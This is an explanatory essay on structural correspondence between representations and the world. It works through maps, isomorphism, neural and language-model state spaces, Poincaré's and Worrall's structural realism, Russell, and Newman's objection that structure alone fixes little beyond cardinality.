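# Structural correspondence between mind and world, and what it would require of a machine

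## What it means for two things to share a structure

Two things correspond structurally when the parts of each are related to one another in matching patterns. The usual example is a road map, whose dots are arranged like the towns they stand for, even though ink is nothing like asphalt. Philosophers use the idea to explain how a mind could know or represent a world that it does not physically resemble, and some, following the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, hold that relations are all we can know of that world. Neuroscientists rely on it when they describe a map in an animal's brain, as do AI researchers when they look for one inside a program. The philosopher Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives underground maps and nautical charts as the standard cases, and traces the comparison between minds and maps to Frank Ramsey's remark, published posthumously in 1931,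 that beliefs are maps by which we steer.

### Structure, isomorphism and homomorphism

A structure is a set of elements and the relations among them. The elements can be anything, such as towns, musical notes, people or neurons. Seven people at a bus stop form one structure under the relation "stands ahead of" and another under "is a parent of", so specifying a structure requires naming its relations as well as its elements.

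An isomorphism pairs the elements of two structures one to one, so that every chosen relation holds among elements of one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, traces the word to the Greek for "equal" and "form", and notes that English writers first applied it to substances that crystallise in the same shapes. Whether two things are isomorphic depends on which relations are chosen. Isaac's example is the whole numbers and the fractions. A mathematician can pair them one to one with none left over, so they match as bare collections. But they do not match under the relation "is less than", because there is another fraction between any two fractions, while no whole number lies between 2 and 3.

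A homomorphism is a weaker mapping that preserves the chosen relations but may merge elements or leave some out, as when a national map shows two adjoining villages as one dot and omits a third. Most measuring instruments work this way. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, describes a thermometer whose column moves only in whole centimetres from 0 to 100. There are far more temperatures between 0 °C and 100 °C than the column's 101 possible heights, so no one-to-one pairing is possible and many temperatures share a height. The mapping still preserves order, because a higher temperature never produces a shorter column.

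Philosophers often write the condition as a formula. Call the inner elements v₁, v₂ and so on, and let V be a relation among them. Call the outer elements h₁, h₂ and so on, and let H be a relation among those. In the version that Artiga gives, V corresponds to H if there is a function f that assigns an outer element to each inner one, so that for every pair i and j:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds exactly when H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) holds.

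If f pairs the elements one to one with none left over on either side, the mapping is an isomorphism. Relations with more places, such as "lies between", follow the same pattern with more terms in the brackets. Maley defines the function in the opposite direction, from the world to the instrument. The direction makes no difference for a one-to-one pairing, but for a coarser mapping it determines which side can lose detail. A function from inner to outer lets several inner elements stand for one outer thing, while a function from outer to inner lets one inner element stand for several outer things, as the thermometer's heights do.

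### Four towns on a road

Suppose that towns A, B, C and D lie on a straight road at 0, 10, 30 and 60 km. A cartographer marks them as dots a, b, c and d along a line, at 1 cm per km. A transit designer marks the same towns as dots 5 cm apart. Four towns make six pairs:

| Pair | On the road | On the scale map | On the transit diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 km | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| A and C | 30 km | 30 cm | 10 cm |
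| A and D | 60 km | 60 cm | 15 cm |
| B and C | 20 km | 20 cm | 5 cm |
| B and D | 50 km | 50 cm | 10 cm |
| C and D | 30 km | 30 cm | 5 cm |

To check the scale map against the formula, let f take each dot to the town with the same letter. Let V be "lies exactly 20 cm from" and H be "lies exactly 20 km from". V holds only between b and c, and H holds only between B and C. If 30 replaces 20 in both relations, V holds only between a and c and between c and d, and H holds only between the corresponding pairs of towns. The relations also match at 10, 50 and 60, so the map is isomorphic to the road with respect to distance.

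The transit diagram keeps the order of the stations, since b still lies between a and c, but it doesn't preserve distance. A and C are as far apart as C and D on the road, yet the diagram puts 10 cm between the first pair and 5 cm between the second. A passenger counting stops does not need the distances. Harry Beck, an engineering draughtsman, redrew the London Underground on this principle in 1931. Londonist's *The History Of The Tube Map* (2016) quotes Beck's description of the work, which included "evening out the distance between stations". According to TfL's *Original 1933 Tube map*, Beck took the style from the circuit diagrams he worked with in his day job. London Museum's *How Harry Beck revolutionised the Tube map* classes the result as a diagram rather than a map, because its straight lines distort the geography.

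Even if the letters are rubbed off the scale map, someone who has the list of road distances can still work out which dot is which town. A is 10, 30 and 60 km from the other towns, B is 10, 20 and 50 km from them, C is 20, 30 and 30 km, and D is 30, 50 and 60 km. Each town has a different set of distances, so the distances alone identify every dot.

This stops working if the towns are evenly spaced. If A, B, C and D are at 0, 20, 40 and 60 km, reversing the road swaps A with D and B with C but changes none of the distances. The distance from A to B becomes the distance from D to C, which is also 20 km, and the distance from A to C becomes the distance from D to B, which is also 40 km. B and C are still 20 km apart, and A and D are still 60 km apart. A swap that leaves all the relations in a structure unchanged is called a symmetry of the structure. Because A and D both have the other towns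 at 20, 40 and 60 km, a traveller can use the distances to tell an end town from a middle town, but not to tell the two end towns apart. That requires something outside the list of distances, such as a signpost, a person who points, or a further relation like "lies uphill from".

A structure's symmetries depend on which relations it includes, and dropping relations can add symmetries but never remove any. On the original, uneven road, reversal changes the distances but preserves which town lies between which others. So the transit diagram, without its letters, doesn't show which end of the uneven road is which, while the scale map does.

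### Direct and second-order resemblance

A painter who uses a red patch to depict a red apple relies on a property that the two share. The philosopher O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, calls this first-order resemblance and accepts the usual objection to it as a general account of minds, which is that nothing in the brain has to turn red or round when someone thinks of an apple. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini made the same point about the most literal version of the view when they observed that a chair does not fit into a human skull, in a 2008 passage that *Anxiety about the internal* reproduces.

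Two sets of things have a second-order resemblance when the relations within them are alike but the things themselves are not. In Maley's thermometer, a height of 2 cm might stand for 12 °C and a height of 4 cm for 14 °C. The heights are not warm or cold, but they have the same ordering as the temperatures, with greater heights standing for higher temperatures. O'Brien finds the same arrangement in a thermostat, where the curvature of a metal strip varies with the temperature of the room.

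The scale map is a slightly misleading example because it uses distance to represent distance, so it also resembles the road directly. Four tones at 200, 300, 500 and 800 hertz are a cleaner example. The six differences in frequency between them are 100, 300, 600, 200, 500 and 300 hertz, which match the six road distances at a scale of 10 hertz per kilometre. The tones are therefore isomorphic to the road, even though no tone resembles a town.

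Structural correspondence appeals to people who want a physical account of the mind because brain tissue can mirror the relations among colours, places or faces without having their properties. The same feature leads to the main objection, that such a correspondence is too easy to find because it requires so little of the things it relates.

### Vehicle, target and content

Discussions of representation distinguish the vehicle, the target and the content, which everyday talk of "what a map shows" does not separate. The vehicle is the object or state that does the representing, such as the ink on a map or an inner state of a mind. The target is the thing that someone or something applies the vehicle to, such as a road. The content is what the vehicle conveys about the target, such as that the road has four towns along it at certain distances.

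Suppose the cartographer mistakenly puts dot c at 35 cm. The vehicle, a sheet with a misplaced dot, now has the content that C lies 35 km from A. The target is still the real road, on which C lies 30 km from A, so the map is in error. Without a target there would be no error, since the sheet is a perfect map of some other possible road. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, uses this independence of content and target to answer the objection that a theory based on matching structures cannot account for mistakes. On Bartels's account, the structural match determines the content, and either an intention or a causal link picks out the target.

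On a road map, the printed key and the user's intentions mostly settle which elements and relations count. Isaac points out that this quickly becomes harder without a key. In an oil painting, the elements might be areas of colour, single brushstrokes or even the thickness of the paint. Brains and computer programs have no key either, so anyone who claims to have found a structure in one has to say what its elements and relations are.

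### Brains and networks as sets of points

Researchers usually treat patterns of activity as points in a space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain this for a brain region in *Representational geometry*. Each neuron supplies one dimension, and its activity level is the coordinate on that dimension, so the activity of the whole region at one moment is a single point. The space of all such points is the state space. The distance between two points measures how different the two patterns are.

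Suppose a picture of a cat makes two neurons fire 10 and 40 times a second, a picture of a dog 13 and 44 times, and a picture of a kettle 50 and 10 times. If each pair of rates is plotted as a point, then by Pythagoras the cat's point lies 5 units from the dog's and 50 from the kettle's, and the dog's lies about 50 from the kettle's. Like the six distances on the road, these three form a structure, with activity patterns as elements and distances as relations. A researcher can then ask whether it corresponds to some structure outside the head, such as how alike the three things look.

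Real brain regions have vast numbers of neurons, but their joint activity often occupies only a small part of the space of possible patterns. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) review methods for studying how this activity moves through low-dimensional state spaces. Similarly, a winding road runs through three-dimensional space, but one number, the distance from its start, is enough to specify any position on it.

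The same approach works for an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units. Each unit adds up numbers from other units, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. A state space for the network has one dimension per unit instead of one per neuron. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) describes activity in both brains and artificial networks this way, and cites an experiment in which the number of dimensions was known in advance. The experimenter generated complicated data from a simple two-dimensional space and trained a network to sort the data into ten categories. A second network, which compresses data and then reconstructs them, showed that the first network's internal activity also varied in just two dimensions. This is a real but weak match of structure, because spaces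 with different shapes, such as a flat sheet and the surface of a ball, can both have two dimensions.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Successive layers of units revise each list using the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers usually train the model further, on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check, so that it follows instructions and solves problems.

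At any layer of a language model, a token's list of numbers is a point in a state space, often with thousands of dimensions. When the model processes the names of the four towns, each name yields a point. A researcher can then measure the six distances among those points and compare them with the six distances between the towns along the road.

What a good match would prove depends on the answers to three questions. Can anyone know more about the world than its structure? Is a match of structure enough to make one thing represent another, or must a system also use the match, succeeding at some task because the match is close? And if a machine's inner distances match the distances between towns along a road, what else would it need for its inner states to be about the towns?

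## Poincaré's argument that only relations can be known

The mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré (1854–1912) argued in two books that science cannot reveal what things are, only how they relate to one another. *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) starts from the history of physics and concludes that outside the relations between things "there is no reality knowable". *The Value of Science* (1905) starts from the privacy of sensation, and its argument covers all objective knowledge rather than science alone. A 1913 English edition, *The Foundations of Science*, contains both books.

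### Theories fall and equations survive

By 1900 physicists had discarded so many theories that some people spoke of the bankruptcy of science. Poincaré answered them with the history of theories of light. In the 1820s the French engineer Augustin Fresnel explained light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all space. In the 1860s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained it as a wave in electric and magnetic fields, and physicists later gave up the ether altogether. Poincaré argued that Fresnel's equations remained true through the change because they express real relations. In his view, physicists had only renamed the things related, from "motion" to "electric current", and the things themselves are what "nature will eternally hide from us".

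The reflection of light shows how exact the agreement can be. Suppose light in air meets a sheet of glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at a smaller angle t. The light vibrates parallel to the surface, and the incoming, reflected and transmitted waves have amplitudes 1, r and s. The refractive indices n₁ and n₂ measure how much air and glass slow the light.

Fresnel assumed that the ether does not tear at the surface, so the ether on both sides moves together:

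1 + r = s

He also assumed that the vibration loses no energy there. With an ether that is denser in glass but equally stiff, this gives

n₁ cos i (1 − r²) = n₂ cos t · s²

and dividing this equation by the previous one leaves

n₁ cos i (1 − r) = n₂ cos t · s.

Maxwell's theory has no solid that could tear. Instead, the electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + r = s. So must the magnetic field, which for a non-magnetic material like glass gives n₁ cos i (1 − r) = n₂ cos t · s. These are the two equations that Fresnel had, so they have the same solution:

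r = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

When this light hits glass with a refractive index of 1.5 at 45°, t is about 28° and r is about −0.30, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the light's energy. In Fresnel's theory r is the ratio of two movements of the ether, and in Maxwell's it is the ratio of two electric fields, but the number is the same.

With the steps written out, the argument from theory change runs as follows:

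1. Scientists have repeatedly replaced successful theories with others that deny the existence of the things the old theories described.
2. The equations of the old theories survive in the new ones.
3. Those equations express relations among things that nobody can observe.
4. We have reason to believe the parts of a theory that survive replacement, and not the parts that don't.
5. So we have reason to believe what our theories imply about relations, but not what they imply about the nature of things.

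Defenders of science usually answer the claim about discarded theories by counting only mature theories that predicted something new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), both the ether theory and the theory that heat is a fluid pass that test. The philosopher Stathis Psillos argues instead that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. But a rigid solid is very different from an immaterial field, so Fresnel would still have been wrong about its nature.

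Fresnel's equations survived unchanged, but more often an old equation survives only as an approximation, as when the equations of quantum mechanics reduce to those of classical mechanics for large numbers of particles. Poincaré knew this, and pointed out that precise measurements had shown Fresnel's reflection laws to be slightly off, because real surfaces have a thin transition layer. He also discussed Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which assumed that heat is indestructible. The theory contained false relations as well as true ones, and Rudolf Clausius later removed the false ones. An engineer who accepted the theory in 1830 could not have told which relations were sound, and anyone who applies Poincaré's argument to current theories faces the same difficulty.

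Someone could also accept that equations survive but deny that they describe anything hidden. Physicists expect a new theory to reproduce the old one's successful predictions, so some of the mathematics would carry over even if it were only a device for prediction. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's version of this worry, that the retention of structure may be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". The reflection case partly answers this. Fresnel could measure the brightness of reflected light, which depends on r², but not the amplitudes. The two theories share the equations that link the amplitudes, so they agree on more than the measurements that both had to fit.

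The argument's weakest point is that the history of science can't establish what Poincaré wanted to conclude. He held that questions about the nature of things are meaningless, not merely unanswered. History can show that scientists have often been wrong about the nature of things, but not that they always will be. Brading and Crull (2017), in *Epistemic Structural Realism and Poincaré's Philosophy of Science*, point out that the argument would lose its force if physicists kept the same basic entities for long enough.

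### Worrall's revival and the line between structure and nature

The philosopher John Worrall revived the argument from theory change in 1989 to settle a dispute about scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. He inferred that the central terms of current theories will probably turn out to refer to nothing too. Philosophers call this inference the pessimistic meta-induction.

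Worrall wanted to keep what was right in both. He argued that Fresnel's success was no miracle, because Fresnel had the structure of light right, and that the loss of the ether doesn't matter, because nobody should have believed in that part of the theory. His position, now called epistemic structural realism, is that science gives us knowledge of the relations among unobservable things but not of their nature. Relations can survive a change of theory even when they aren't expressed as equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. Antoine Lavoisier replaced it with oxygen, which burning things take up. Both theories classed burning, breathing and the formation of a metal's calx (its rust or ash) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse.

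In 1998 James Ladyman distinguished Worrall's epistemic structural realism from a bolder view, ontic structural realism, on which structure is all that exists. An epistemic structural realist thinks that an electron has some nature of its own that physics leaves unknown, while an ontic structural realist thinks the electron is nothing more than its place in a pattern of relations. The ontic view needs further argument, because a limit on what people can know is not necessarily a limit on what exists. Poincaré had encountered something like this view, and remarked that one could understand how somebody got carried away into saying that the world is only a differential equation, but he called the claim paradoxical.

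Psillos objects that structure and nature can't be separated in the way Worrall needs (reported in Votsis 2005, *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*). He argues that physicists identify unobservable things by what they do, and a thing's properties are part of what makes it do that, so whoever knows an electron's causal role already knows something about its properties. A good test case is Fresnel's claim that light vibrates across the direction of the ray rather than along it, which is also part of Maxwell's theory. Psillos can count this as a discovery about the nature of light, while Worrall can count it as a relation between two directions.

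Structuralists reply that to know a property by its role is to know its place in a pattern, not what occupies that place. In Votsis's formulation, we can pin down physical objects, and their properties and relations, only up to isomorphism. A structuralist can therefore agree that charge affects how electrons behave but deny that anyone knows more about charge than that. This reply clearly separates what we can know from what we can't, but it also narrows what we can't know. A thing's "nature" now means whatever is left once a physicist has described everything the thing does, and few realists ever claimed to know that.

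### Sensations stay private and relations do not

In *The Value of Science*, Poincaré asks us to imagine that a cherry and a poppy give him sensation A and a leaf gives him sensation B, while his neighbour has them the other way round. Both men learned to call cherries red and leaves green, so their words agree and neither will discover the difference. They can discover, however, that the cherry and the poppy match for both of them. Poincaré concludes that relations between sensations can pass from one mind to another, but the quality of a sensation cannot. He adds that the relations must hold among sensations that people really have, since otherwise a well-constructed novel would count as objective.

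Brading and Crull reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. Objective knowledge is common to everyone.
2. Whatever is common to everyone can be communicated.
3. Only knowledge of relations can be communicated.
4. So objective knowledge is knowledge of relations.

Poincaré's opening premise is close to a definition of "objective" as what many thinking beings share and all could share. His conclusion therefore concerns what people can agree on, and it does not follow that the relations hold in a world independent of minds. A reader who uses "objective" to mean "true whether or not anyone thinks so" can reject the premise, because a whole population might share an illusion.

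Poincaré's step from "common" to "communicable" has a gap. He and his neighbour might have the same sensation when they look at a cherry, even though neither could tell the other so. The sensation would then be common to both without being communicable. The step works only if "common" means that people can establish that they share the sensation, so the conclusion is again about what people can check.

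In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected to the claim that only relations can be communicated. He thought relations also have a felt quality, so only their abstract structure can pass between minds. *Poincaré's Radical Ontology* (Holder, 2022) illustrates the difference between a relation and its structure with two sets. "Greater than" orders the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the same way that "bigger than" orders the Eiffel Tower, Australia and Jupiter. These are different relations with the same structure. Holder defends Poincaré by arguing that two sighted people can confirm that cherries match poppies without knowing how red looks to each other, as long as both know what it is to see a colour. This works between people with similar senses, who were the only people Poincaré had in mind. Someone blind from birth could learn that cherries and poppies match in some respect, and which other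 things match them, but that is much nearer to what Carnap meant by structure.

The cherry example also assumes that two colours could be exchanged without anyone noticing. If the neighbour's red and green were exchanged and nothing else changed, an orange would look more like a leaf to him than like a cherry, and we could discover the difference by asking him which it resembled more. To stay hidden, the exchange has to be a symmetry of the whole structure of colour experience, like the reversal of the evenly spaced towns. Poincaré took for granted that human colour experience has such a symmetry, but whether it does is a question for experiment.

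### What Poincaré believed

Worrall presented Poincaré as the first epistemic structural realist, and many philosophers followed him. Brading and Crull think this gets both his reasons and his realism wrong. Poincaré takes up the supposed bankruptcy of science only in the tenth of the thirteen chapters of *Science and Hypothesis*, after he has set out his view on other grounds, and they read his answer to it as a corollary of that view. Those grounds are partly Kantian, because he thought the mind supplies some of the principles that make knowledge possible. One is the power to conceive of repeating an act indefinitely, on which arithmetic rests. Brading and Crull suggest that the same power lets scientists generalise, but only about relations. They concede that Poincaré never states this argument.

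Poincaré held that the axioms of geometry are conventions, rather than truths of reason or experimental findings. People choose them for convenience, with experience as a guide, much as they chose the metric system. He extended this view to the principles of mechanics. A realist who relies on Poincaré therefore has to explain how principles people chose can describe relations that hold regardless of that choice. Brading and Crull find no such explanation in Poincaré's work.

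Holder argues that *Science and Hypothesis* and *The Value of Science* contradict each other. The first mentions real objects that nature hides from us, while the introduction to the second calls a reality completely independent of the mind impossible. In the closing essays of *The Value of Science*, Poincaré writes that "the external world exists" means the same as "it is more convenient to suppose that it exists", and that the ether is no less real than any external body. Holder concludes that Poincaré counts only relations among sensations as objective there. Holder calls this a structuralist form of empiricism, because on this view theories are valuable for the order they reveal in experience, but declines to call Poincaré an empiricist, since his general outlook was Kantian. On Holder's reading, Poincaré thought there was no fact of the matter about whether an external world exists,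 and was not merely withholding judgement.

The passages from the two books are hard to reconcile. Holder accepts that Worrall's view appears in *Science and Hypothesis*, and seems right that it is missing from *The Value of Science*. It is less clear that Poincaré changed his mind, since the later book's closing essays grew out of a paper from 1902, the year *Science and Hypothesis* appeared. Holder doesn't explain the conflict, but identifies a problem for the later book's position. If external objects exist only by convention, it is natural to ask why other minds don't too, and without other minds nothing is objective in Poincaré's sense. Holder thinks Poincaré can avoid this problem if the existence of minds doesn't depend on that of external objects.

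Worrall's argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because the equations for reflected light survived whatever Poincaré thought about them.

### Russell's route through perception

The philosopher Bertrand Russell reached a similar conclusion in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) without relying on the history of science. According to Votsis, Russell held that we are directly aware only of percepts, the basic units of perception, which lie at the end of causal chains that begin in the outside world. Russell reasoned from percepts back to their causes using two principles. Different percepts have different causes, and relations among percepts have the same logical and mathematical properties as relations among their causes. He concluded that we can infer a great deal about the structure of the physical world.

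Russell saw that the first principle does not work in reverse, because different causes can produce the same percept. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning. Psillos objected that Russell therefore has not established an isomorphism between percepts and the world. Votsis accepts this but thinks it harmless, because the percepts can still be isomorphic to part of the world's structure. The thermometer that moves in whole centimetres loses detail in the same way.

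The argument depends mostly on the mirroring principle, which does not follow from the principle that different percepts have different causes. Suppose three lamps of 10, 20 and 30 watts look medium, bright and dim respectively. The different percepts have different causes, but we could not learn the order of power from the order of brightness. Russell needs percepts to preserve relations as well as differences, and Votsis admits that Russell is unclear about why we should think they do. Votsis defends the principle by saying that it is hard to see how we could otherwise know the outside world. That is a good reason to hope that the principle is true, but it would not persuade a sceptic that it is.

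Even with both principles, Russell's inference yields only abstract structure. It would show that some relation orders the lamps the way brightness orders the percepts, but not which relation it is. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing.

### From knowing relations to representing them

Poincaré, Worrall and Russell were asking what people can know. Their arguments do not establish that a mind represents the world by containing a matching structure, because a person can know a structure without having anything inside that is arranged like it. The six road distances, read aloud in any order, convey how the four towns lie along the road, though nothing in the reading is spaced as the towns are. Fresnel's formula describes how light behaves at a surface, but it is a row of symbols. So even if all knowledge is knowledge of relations, the brain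 might store that knowledge as something more like sentences than maps. Conversely, a brain might contain maps even if people could also know the nature of things.

Poincaré is hard to cite in support of the claim that mind and world correspond in structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* (2013) notes that his account of how geometry applies to physics rules out an isomorphism with a reality given in advance. Russell comes closer, because he thought that percepts share a structure with their causes. But he used this shared structure to justify inferences from percepts to the world, and in his account the causal chain determined which part of the world a percept belonged to. The claim that shared structure itself makes an inner state represent something needs a separate argument.

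## Newman's objection that structure alone says almost nothing

Any such argument has to deal with Newman's objection to Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Newman had heard Russell give part of the book as lectures in 1926 and had helped with two of its chapters (Grattan-Guinness 2012, *Logic, Topology and Physics*). In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he praised Russell's definition of structure but argued that people who know only the structure of the world know hardly more than how many things it contains.

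### Four spoons with the distances of four towns

Newman's argument depends on a theorem: any collection can have any structure, provided that it has the right number of members.

Four spoons in a drawer can be given the same structure as the four towns at 0, 10, 30 and 60 km along the road, however the spoons lie. We pair spoon 1 with A, spoon 2 with B, spoon 3 with C and spoon 4 with D, then define a relation among the spoons by calling two of them "30 apart" exactly when their towns are 30 km apart. Spoons 1 and 3 are then 30 apart, and so are spoons 3 and 4, but no other pair is. Similar definitions for 10, 20, 50 and 60 complete the structure. There are 24 ways to pair the spoons with the towns, and each assigns the distances to the spoons differently.

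The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose a relation R holds among the members of a set U, and a collection C has as many members as U.

1. Because the numbers are equal, some function g pairs the members of U one to one with the members of C.
2. Define a relation R′ on C by the rule that R′(g(x), g(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) holds.
3. Under this rule g preserves the relation in both directions, so g is an isomorphism, and C has the same structure under R′ as U has under R.

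If U has several relations, the same rule copies each of them. If C has more members than U, the copy takes up only part of C. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis (2003) proves the theorem in this broader form.

Logicians usually treat a relation as just the set of pairs it holds between. The set containing the pairs 1–3 and 3–4 exists whether or not anything about the spoons explains it, so "30 apart" counts as a relation among them, even if it may not seem like a genuine one. Newman pointed out that Russell's own definition of a relation was just as broad.

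### Why the world's structure comes down to a number

Russell thought we can know that some relation gives the unperceived world a certain structure, W, but not which relation it is. By Newman's theorem, any world with enough things in it has some relation that gives it structure W. Russell's claim therefore tells us only about how many things the unperceived world contains.

Newman thought this must be wrong, because physicists discover the structure of the world by looking for evidence. His example was the question of whether matter consists of atoms. He compared it with the London Underground, which is easiest to describe by giving the layout of each station separately and then a map that shows every station as a dot. In that sense, stations are the "atoms" of the Underground. Whether matter also falls into clusters like this is a real question, but it stops being one if any relation counts,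 because every large enough collection falls into such clusters under some relation.

Excluding made-up relations would achieve little because, as Newman showed, real ones can easily replace them. He called a made-up relation fictitious, meaning that its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Suppose four things are named a, α, β and γ, and someone declares that a relation holds between a and each of the others. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation that holds between exactly the same pairs. If someone puts each spoon on its town on a map, "is on a town 30 km from the town under" is also a real relation among the spoons.

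The alphabet relation is real but trivial, so Russell would have to say that W comes from an important relation. But on his own view, all we can know about a relation among unperceived things is which things it holds between, so we could not compare the importance of such relations. The only alternative was to count importance "among the prime unanalysable qualities of the constituents of the world", which Newman considered absurd.

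He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested "causal proximity", which holds between events that overlap or happen next to each other. The claim that the world has structure W under causal proximity is substantial, but whoever makes it knows more than structure. In Votsis's summary, Russell's doctrine is either trivial or false.

Russell conceded at once, telling Newman in a letter of 24 April 1928 that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He added that he had not really meant that we know nothing but structure, because he had always assumed that percepts are continuous in space and time with the rest of the world. On that assumption, a relation that people perceive among their percepts could also hold among things they don't perceive. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the letter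 as we have it lacks a crucial "not". Either way, Russell agreed with Newman in his later work. According to Grattan-Guinness, Russell wrote in 1948 that a claim about the geometry of space-time has empirical content only if the relation that orders events comes from experience. Russell never explained how experience could acquaint us with a relation that also holds among things we don't experience.

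### Ramsey sentences and modern structural realism

Few philosophers noticed Newman's paper until Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, turned its argument against modern structural realists. Many of them, including Worrall, express a theory's structure with a Ramsey sentence, a device Frank Ramsey invented in 1929. To form one, you replace each of the theory's terms for something unobservable with a variable and put "there is some property or relation such that" in front.

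Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, illustrates the procedure by replacing "Max Born is the grandfather of Olivia Newton-John" with "There is some relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John". The original sentence is true, but the false sentence "Max Born is the dentist of Olivia Newton-John" has the same Ramsey sentence.

Structural realists replace only the terms for unobservable things and leave the rest in place. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, take an example from the philosopher Grover Maxwell, in which the whole theory is that if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence is:

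There are two properties such that, if anything has both, a Geiger counter clicks.

This is true even if no counter ever clicks. Nothing is both a spoon and not a spoon, so those two properties satisfy the sentence. If we add that something has both properties, the sentence becomes true exactly when some counter clicks, because "is identical to itself" can serve as both. Neither version retains any information about radium.

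Demopoulos and Friedman argued that Newman's objection applies to any theory. If a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, it follows logically that its Ramsey sentence is true, provided the world contains enough things. A structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes no more than an empiricist who trusts science only about what people can observe, except for a claim about how many things there are.

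Fresnel's equations for reflected light have this problem too. Their Ramsey sentence is that there are two quantities, r and s, which satisfy both equations, and that the square of r gives the brightness of the reflection. But if the brightness is what Fresnel predicted, we can construct such quantities by setting r to minus the square root of the brightness and s to 1 + r. For glass at 45°, r is then about −0.30 and s about 0.70. So the agreement between Fresnel and Maxwell about unmeasured amplitudes is substantial only if an amplitude is more than a number that satisfies the equations.

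Ketland found that Demopoulos and Friedman had put their result slightly too strongly, since a Ramsey sentence can be false even if all the theory's observable consequences are true. For the Ramsey sentence to be true, the theory must also have a model (a structure in which all its sentences are true) that matches the observable world exactly and contains the right number of unobservable things. Frigg and Votsis note that this makes a difference only for theories with infinite models, though most theories that involve numbers have them. The correction does not help structural realists, because the only thing the Ramsey sentence adds about the unobservable world is still how many things it contains.

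### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam later argued that even the truth of every sentence in a language does not determine what the words refer to. Suppose we have a complete list of truths about the distances between the four towns. Now let "A" refer to town B, "B" to C, "C" to D and "D" to A. This makes "A is 10 km from B" false, because B is 20 km from C. We can make the sentence true again by also changing what "is 10 km from" means. Only A and B are really 10 km apart, so we let the phrase hold only between B and C, the towns that "A" and "B" now name. "B is 10 km from C" is still false, because its names now refer to C and D. If we change every other relation in the same way, every sentence keeps its original truth value, although every name refers to the wrong town.

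Adding the sentence "'A' refers to A" does not help, because we can reinterpret "refers" as well. Putnam used the argument against realists who think that even an ideal theory could be false. Demopoulos and Friedman compare Putnam's argument with Newman's, but could find no clear statement of what Putnam's implies for realism in general. They conclude only that Russell and the philosophers who followed him had misunderstood how theoretical terms refer.

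### Carnap's railway map

Rudolf Carnap seemed to show the opposite in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau* after its German title. He imagined an unlabelled railway map of Europe and Asia that distorts distances but shows every connection correctly. Carnap argued that someone who knows the real network can still work out which dot is which station. They start with the junctions where the most lines meet, and if several tie, they compare the neighbouring stations, then the neighbours of those, and so on.

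A network of seven stations shows how this works. Three branch lines leave a junction, with one, two and three further stations on them. The junction is the only station where three lines meet, and each of the others can be identified by the length of its branch and its position on that branch. But if the longest branch loses its last station, two branches have two stations each. Swapping those branches leaves every connection unchanged, so their stations can no longer be told apart from the map alone. Carnap's method therefore works only for a structure without symmetries. He accepted this and proposed adding further relations to distinguish any stations that the method could not.

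His method also assumes that the lines on the map stand for railway connections. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven names to the dots on the original map. If the lines may stand for any relation at all, every assignment is correct, because by Newman's theorem some relation among the seven towns fits it, but only one is correct if the lines stand for railway track. Putnam's scrambling fails for the same reason, since it requires changing what "is connected by rail to" means. Carnap's map is thus compatible with Newman's theorem, and it shows how much someone can learn from structure when they already know which relation the map depicts.

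Carnap ran into the difficulty when he tried to define everything in science by structure alone, including his one basic relation, a remembered similarity between experiences. According to Demopoulos and Friedman, he noticed that shuffling the experiences produces other relations with the same structure. He therefore required the relation to be "founded", meaning roughly that it is natural and that people can experience it, and suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Foundedness is much like the unanalysable importance that Newman had rejected.

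### Restricting the relations

David Lewis suggested in 1983, in reply to Putnam, that only natural relations count, meaning those that mark real divisions in the world. "Has more mass than" is a plausible example, while "30 apart" among the spoons is not. If Lewis is right, the claim that some relation gives the world structure W is no longer trivial, because set theory doesn't guarantee that a natural relation does so. No one has to know which natural relation it is.

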